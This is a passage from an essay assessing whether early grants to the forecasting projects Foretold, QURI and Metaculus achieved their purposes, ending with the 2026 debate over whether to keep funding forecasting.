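A commenter on the first post asked what forecasting added to the usual approach of hiring several people, giving each some questions and paying them by the quality of their work. An employer can reward clear explanations or a convincing argument that the employer is biased, while this system rewards only agreement with the judge. Gooen replied that participants could learn from a visible average and that a standard process would be easier to improve, but he expected such systems to be relatively expensive in the short term. Another commenter noted that forecasters from the same community might share Van Nostrand's biases,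 so they could predict her answers well and still be wrong. Gooen agreed that the experiment could not show that the answers were true.

The researchers worried that the easiest questions to outsource might not be the most important. In their example, a crowd that always predicts that an investor will turn a start-up down could be right 99 times out of 100 and still miss the one investment that makes nearly all the money. That is a serious problem for a fund that practises hits-based giving.

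A commenter on the second post called it the most serious real-life attempt at amplification they could remember, but did not find the results very surprising. The team planned follow-ups with several judges and with a scoring rule that rewarded people for helping each other. The EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* page lists one related study from November 2020, in which Sempere used Foretold for a proof-of-concept experiment on predicting the value of small altruistic projects.

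### QURI after Foretold

Gooen left the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020 to work on QURI full time, and stopped developing Foretold at around the same time. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, he had worked on Foretold for much of 2018 to 2020 and halted "to favor smaller applications and research". That doesn't explain what he thought had gone wrong.

One possible reason comes up in *Conversation on forecasting with Vaniver and Ozzie Gooen*, a discussion that Lagerros published. Vaniver, a LessWrong user, doubted that new forecasting infrastructure would remove the main limits on forecasting. Prediction markets were already easy to run, and many places that might benefit from them still had not adopted them. If that is right, better software could not have helped Foretold much.

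QURI's main product became Squiggle, a programming language for making estimates with probability distributions instead of single numbers. QURI released an early version in 2022, spent a larger share of its time on it, and took over Guesstimate in 2023. Like Foretold, Squiggle lets people express uncertainty in detail, but it does not collect forecasts from a crowd. One researcher can therefore build a useful model in Squiggle without the many participants that a forecasting platform needs.

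QURI also built Squiggle Hub, a site for sharing these models, and RoastMyPost, which uses language models to check the facts and logic of written work. The team stayed small, and for the last year it was mainly Gooen. QURI had a hard time raising money even though it usually asked for much less than $1 million a year.

On 19 June 2026, Gooen announced that QURI was going into maintenance mode. It would keep Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost running, with enough money for at least four years of basic upkeep, but would do no new research or development. Foretold and Metaforecast had not worked for some time, and QURI would now formally close them. Gooen was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He said he had felt constrained by QURI's computing budget, had grown more worried that advanced AI would arrive soon, and expected to do more good in the new job. He gave no separate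 reason for abandoning Foretold.

### Whether the projects achieved their purposes

Sempere's test starts from the stated purpose. Gooen's was to build forecasting infrastructure that effective altruists would use. He built it with most of the features he had promised, and it supported at least one substantial experiment. But Foretold seems to have fallen well short on user activity, the first measure he listed. Taken alone, it seems not to have been as successful as hoped.

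The wider programme did better. Gooen reported in 2026 that researchers still used both Guesstimate and Squiggle. Guesstimate existed before the grant, so the fund can't take credit for it. Squiggle is a plausible replacement of similar value, but other donors paid for much of QURI's work. According to Longterm Wiki, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funds work on the long-term future, gave $650,000 through 2022. The Future Fund gave $200,000 that year. The 2019 grant helped Gooen get started, and the fund perhaps deserves a fifth or a tenth of the eventual credit, though nobody can calculate the share. With Squiggle included, the grant seems to have gone about as well as the fund could reasonably have expected. Sempere could not have counted Squiggle in June 2021, because QURI had not yet released it.

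Lagerros wanted to give AI safety and policy researchers direct access to excellent forecasters. A platform existed and some researchers used it, but it did not become a lasting service. The project instead produced the dictionary, the council and the question database, and Lagerros played a leading part in the amplification experiment. That is a lot of work for $27,000 in living costs. Lagerros, who posts as jacobjacob, described the grants from the fund and BERI as "counterfactually important" for much of what he wrote. There is little sign that other forecasters adopted the three tools, so their value depends mostly on what people learned from them. The grant seems to have paid for useful research but not for the service proposed in the application.

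That judgement could easily be too harsh. Lagerros designed the platform to be private, and an AI safety organisation that used a forecast in an internal decision would have had little reason to announce it. The lack of published examples is therefore only weak evidence against the service, and much weaker than it would be against a public website such as Foretold.

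## What Metaculus became, and whether forecasting platforms repaid their funders

Metaculus grew from a website that nobody ran full time into a company with a chief executive, paid staff and at least $8.5 million from one large donor. The fund's $70,000 probably accounts for a small part of that growth. It is much less certain that the forecasts have improved many decisions, and by 2026 even very successful forecasters disagreed about whether donors should keep paying for them.

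### Habryka's second assessment

Habryka had expected to review grants when their recipients applied again, and Metaculus reapplied within about a year. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) records a further $65,000 grant to make the site useful and available to effective altruist and other organisations. Habryka quoted his doubts from 2019 and explained why he had become more confident.

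His main doubt had been that nobody worked on Metaculus full time, but as far as he knew, it now had a full-time champion, Tamay Besiroglu. He had also worried about competition from the Good Judgment Project, but after using Metaculus more, he thought it had two significant advantages. Users could enter probability distributions, and the team that chose the questions was much better at getting forecasts he cared about. He guessed that other people working on global catastrophic risks would agree.

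This short reassessment is the fund's only public one of any of the three forecasting grants. Habryka said that the pandemic had disrupted his plans and that he was reducing his time on the fund. He did not mention Aguirre's two proposed expansions, the number of users, or whether the 2019 grant had helped to pay Besiroglu. He relied mostly on his own experience as a user, which is reasonable evidence of the site's quality but weak evidence of its wider influence. The two grants totaled $135,000, close to the $150,000 Aguirre had first requested.

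### What Metaculus built

Aguirre's first expansion was a set of social features, including private groups and rewards for sharing information. Some of these features exist. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 with Vox's Future Perfect team* describes Communities, a new feature that let users create and share questions on any topic. In 2025 the site also offered $5,000 in prizes for comments in a tournament about AI.

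The second expansion, a network of linked questions through which news would spread, took much longer. Metaculus announced a feature called Question Links in August 2025, more than six years after the grant, and labelled it experimental. The feature seems well short of the crowd-built model Aguirre had wanted.

Metaculus's community has grown a great deal since 2019, when the whole site had about 10,000 registered users. In February 2025, Metaculus reported that more than 17,000 people had registered for a single contest, run with the hedge fund Bridgewater, over ten times the previous year's number. A contest with the blog Astral Codex Ten had more than 3,000 forecasters, double the year before. Sign-ups overstate regular use, because some people join for a prize or an interest in Bridgewater and never come back. But the Astral Codex Ten contest has continued, and its 2026 edition had a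 $10,000 prize pool and took all its questions from readers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*.

Metaculus also reached well beyond effective altruism. It covered the 2024 elections with a journalist from the Spanish newspaper *El País*, and launched its first tournament in Portuguese with a Brazilian one. In 2025 it ran a policy forecasting challenge with the research organisation RAND.

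Metaculus now has full-time staff. Deger Turan became chief executive in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan*, and in October 2025 the company was hiring for product, engineering, communications and consulting jobs. It has become a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a public purpose as well as profit.

Much of Metaculus's recent work concerns AI. It has long hosted questions about when general AI will arrive, and in 2025 it introduced an index to track how far AI had spread through society. It also runs tournaments in which developers enter forecasting bots, and compares the bots with professional human forecasters. Metaculus reported in 2025 that bots were closing the gap with the professionals in the last quarter of 2024, but that the professionals won easily in the first quarter of 2025 and kept a clear lead in the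 second. In February 2026 the company moved this work to a new site, FutureEval, which has a leaderboard of AI models, and announced another bot tournament for that summer.

AI models have improved so much since mid-2025 that humans may well have lost their lead. Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, invited applications for AI forecasting projects until February 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* said that AI forecasters were close to matching pooled forecasts from non-experts, and would probably soon match or beat the best superforecasters. That would make a large human crowd less valuable, but Metaculus would still have a supply of carefully written questions and a way of scoring the answers, which developers need to test their systems.

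### How much credit the 2019 grant deserves

Metaculus thrived, but it had far richer backers than the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy first supported it in July 2019, four months after the fund's payout, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus — Platform Development*. Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million in May 2022 and later another $3 million. The $70,000 is about 0.8% of the total from those two grants and the fund's own two.

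Early money can account for more of a project's success than its share of the funding. The large grants came three years later, and Metaculus had to survive and improve in the meantime. If there was a 5% chance that it would have stalled for good without the fund's help in 2019, then the grant can be credited with 5% of what followed. The true chance may be lower, because Metaculus had attracted its first 10,000 users before the grant, with nobody working on it full time, and another funder arrived within months.

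A fair estimate of the grant's value also has to subtract the good Open Philanthropy's $8.5 million would otherwise have done. If Metaculus did 10% more good than the best alternative use of that money, keeping it alive would be worth $850,000, and 5% of that is $42,500, less than the grant cost. If Metaculus did twice as much good as the alternative, the 5% would be worth $425,000, about six times the cost. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a grant that rescues a popular website isn't necessarily a good one. The grant's value also depends on how useful the forecasts were.

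### Whether the forecasts improved decisions

Chevalier, a Metaculus staff member, wrote in *Predictions as public works project* that forecasting should lead to smarter decisions but that no one knows the best way to make this happen. Newcomers, for example, don't know what to do with a forecast of 75%.

Metaculus has a few possible successes. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* mentions its COVID-19 predictions for El Paso, which seem to have been useful to the local government. Metaculus has also worked with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and with GiveWell. Even so, public accounts of a decision that changed because of a Metaculus forecast are hard to find.

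The El Paso example comes from an author who doubted the usual explanation, that decision-makers ignore forecasts, was the main problem within effective altruism. The author had seen people who wanted to use crowd forecasts but did not get useful ones. A commenter in a later debate really wanted answers to most of the questions they asked on Metaculus, but rarely changed their mind because so few people made forecasts, which can happen on specialised questions even when a site has thousands of users.

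The argument became more public in February 2024, when Open Philanthropy made forecasting an official area for grants. Tereick (2024) announced the change in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, and many replies were sceptical. Eli Lifland, a forecaster affiliated with two forecasting groups, wrote on 8 March that Metaculus and INFER, another platform funded by Open Philanthropy, had been "underwhelming" in public impact per dollar, considering their usefulness to important decision-makers, their activity and the quality of users' explanations. He thought private influence might make up for this, but doubted it. He later said that his comment had sounded too confident and too harsh on projects unrelated to AI.

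Ozzie Gooen agreed with much of this but defended the platforms. He compared forecasting to accounting, which rarely produces one big decision but keeps an organisation heading in a better direction. He relied heavily on prediction markets to understand topics in effective altruism, though he thought a lot of Metaculus was not useful at all. The comparison is fair, but organisations pay for their own accountants, and a benefit of this kind is almost impossible to measure.

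In the same discussion, Habryka guessed that forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive had shifted more altruistic money than any other research in the previous few years. That is the strongest claim anyone made for forecasting's influence, and it comes from the person who recommended the 2019 grants. But much of that work consists of long reports by a few researchers, which Lifland had deliberately excluded from his criticism of platforms.

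Tereick conceded that this kind of forecasting had been less successful than people might have expected ten years earlier. He still thought the basic case was good, because more accurate information should lead to better decisions, and pointed out that forecasting made up only about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending.

### The 2026 argument for stopping

In spring 2026, Marcus Abramovitch argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that forecasting had been funded for long enough. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and had made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, so he stood to gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. He estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and he named Metaculus and Squiggle among the recipients.

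Abramovitch could not find decisions that forecasting had demonstrably improved. He wrote that people working on other causes could point to hens out of cages or lives saved from malaria. He thought that forecasting survived because it was a fun game that felt productive, and that its supporters had started with a tool and then looked for a problem it could solve. He also used the idea of hits-based giving against them, arguing that a funder who bets on large successes has to stop when they don't come.

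Abramovitch's total is rough, but its order of magnitude is believable. A representative of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, denied that it had received millions in funding, and he accepted the correction. The largest Open Philanthropy grants that commenters listed in 2024 come to about $23 million, and another commenter put the forecasting programme's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. Together these come to about $39 million, excluding grants made in 2024, smaller grants and money from other donors.

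Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote the longest reply, later reposted as *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He shared many of Abramovitch's concerns and said forecasting research had fallen far short of what he had dreamed of. But he said his institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, mostly in ways he could not describe publicly.

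He could describe one case. Participants in the institute's Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament had predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, and the results showed that progress on those tests did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving told the institute that these results had played a part in its decision to fund better tests, and cited the tournament when it announced the programme. This is an example of forecasts affecting a decision, although Coefficient Giving was also a major funder of forecasting.

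One commenter on Abramovitch's post objected that showing a forecast had informed a policy was not enough, because the policy might have been just as good or better without it. Rosenberg replied that he had shown the confidential evidence to funders and let them judge it. That may be the best he can do, but outsiders have to trust him and the funders, who both have reasons to think the money was well spent. Another commenter noted that superforecasters in the tournament had given AI only a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and worried that advice based on such views could make companies' policies worse. Rosenberg answered that his institute's work with companies was mostly about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists had tended to agree.

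Rosenberg's reply, even if it is right, does little to defend Metaculus. He argued that ordinary platforms don't attract the experts whom policymakers trust, and that his institute's research was meant to fill this gap. A forecaster at the Swift Centre wrote that they liked Metaculus but that it had received a lot of money in five years and "not clearly changed much". The centre's other representative would still spend hundreds of thousands of dollars to maintain sites like Metaculus as a public good, because commercial markets attract too little trading on many useful questions.

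A superforecaster who made grants at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, took a middle position. They thought the evidence didn't justify the enthusiasm for forecasting, but that it was too early to call the work useless. They saw little point in paying for more precision, because no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. They had more hope for helping institutions make their own forecasts. While investigating a grant to a security think tank, they had found that almost everyone they interviewed valued the process more than the numbers, because it made people write clear questions and state their disagreements openly. If that is right, a public website provides the less valuable part, since the decision-makers who read its forecasts haven't done the thinking behind them.

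Research on crowds also weakens the case for a very large site. An economist who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science studies told Abramovitch that averaging just five forecasts gives much of the benefit of a crowd, and averaging ten gives more. She was defending forecasting, which she uses to plan her own experiments. She was also preparing a randomised trial of whether forecasts affect decisions, which would provide a kind of evidence this debate has mostly lacked.

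### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving had already announced, on 25 February 2026, that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer AI forecasting proposals than it had planned. The fund stopped operating on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other programmes, including one on advanced AI. It gave no reason for the closure in either notice, so the decision doesn't show that it had come to agree with the critics. Abramovitch was pleased, but expected Coefficient Giving to keep spending at least $5 million a year on forecasting.

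One commenter thought the change would improve the grants, because forecasting projects would now have to compete with other work on the same problem. Metaculus would have to show that a tournament about AI does more good than, say, another AI safety researcher. The Long-Term Future Fund never made that comparison publicly in 2019, and it is unlikely to do so now. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* sets out how its managers would spend the remaining money.

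### Whether the Metaculus grant succeeded

The Metaculus grant looks good by Sempere's test. Habryka mainly wanted the site to have a champion, and it had one about a year later. Aguirre wanted a larger community and got it, but he got only part of the new software, and most of that came too late for the 2019 money to have paid for it. Metaculus has done better than Habryka's worries in 2019 suggested, at least when judged on activity, as Sempere's public examples were.

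Aguirre also hoped to improve decisions, but there is little public evidence of that. This is a more serious objection to the millions that came later than to the $70,000 grant, since even some critics of forecasting would happily spend that much to keep a good public site running. Because the grant deserves credit for only a little of Metaculus's later growth, "as successful as expected" seems a fairer grade than "more successful than expected".
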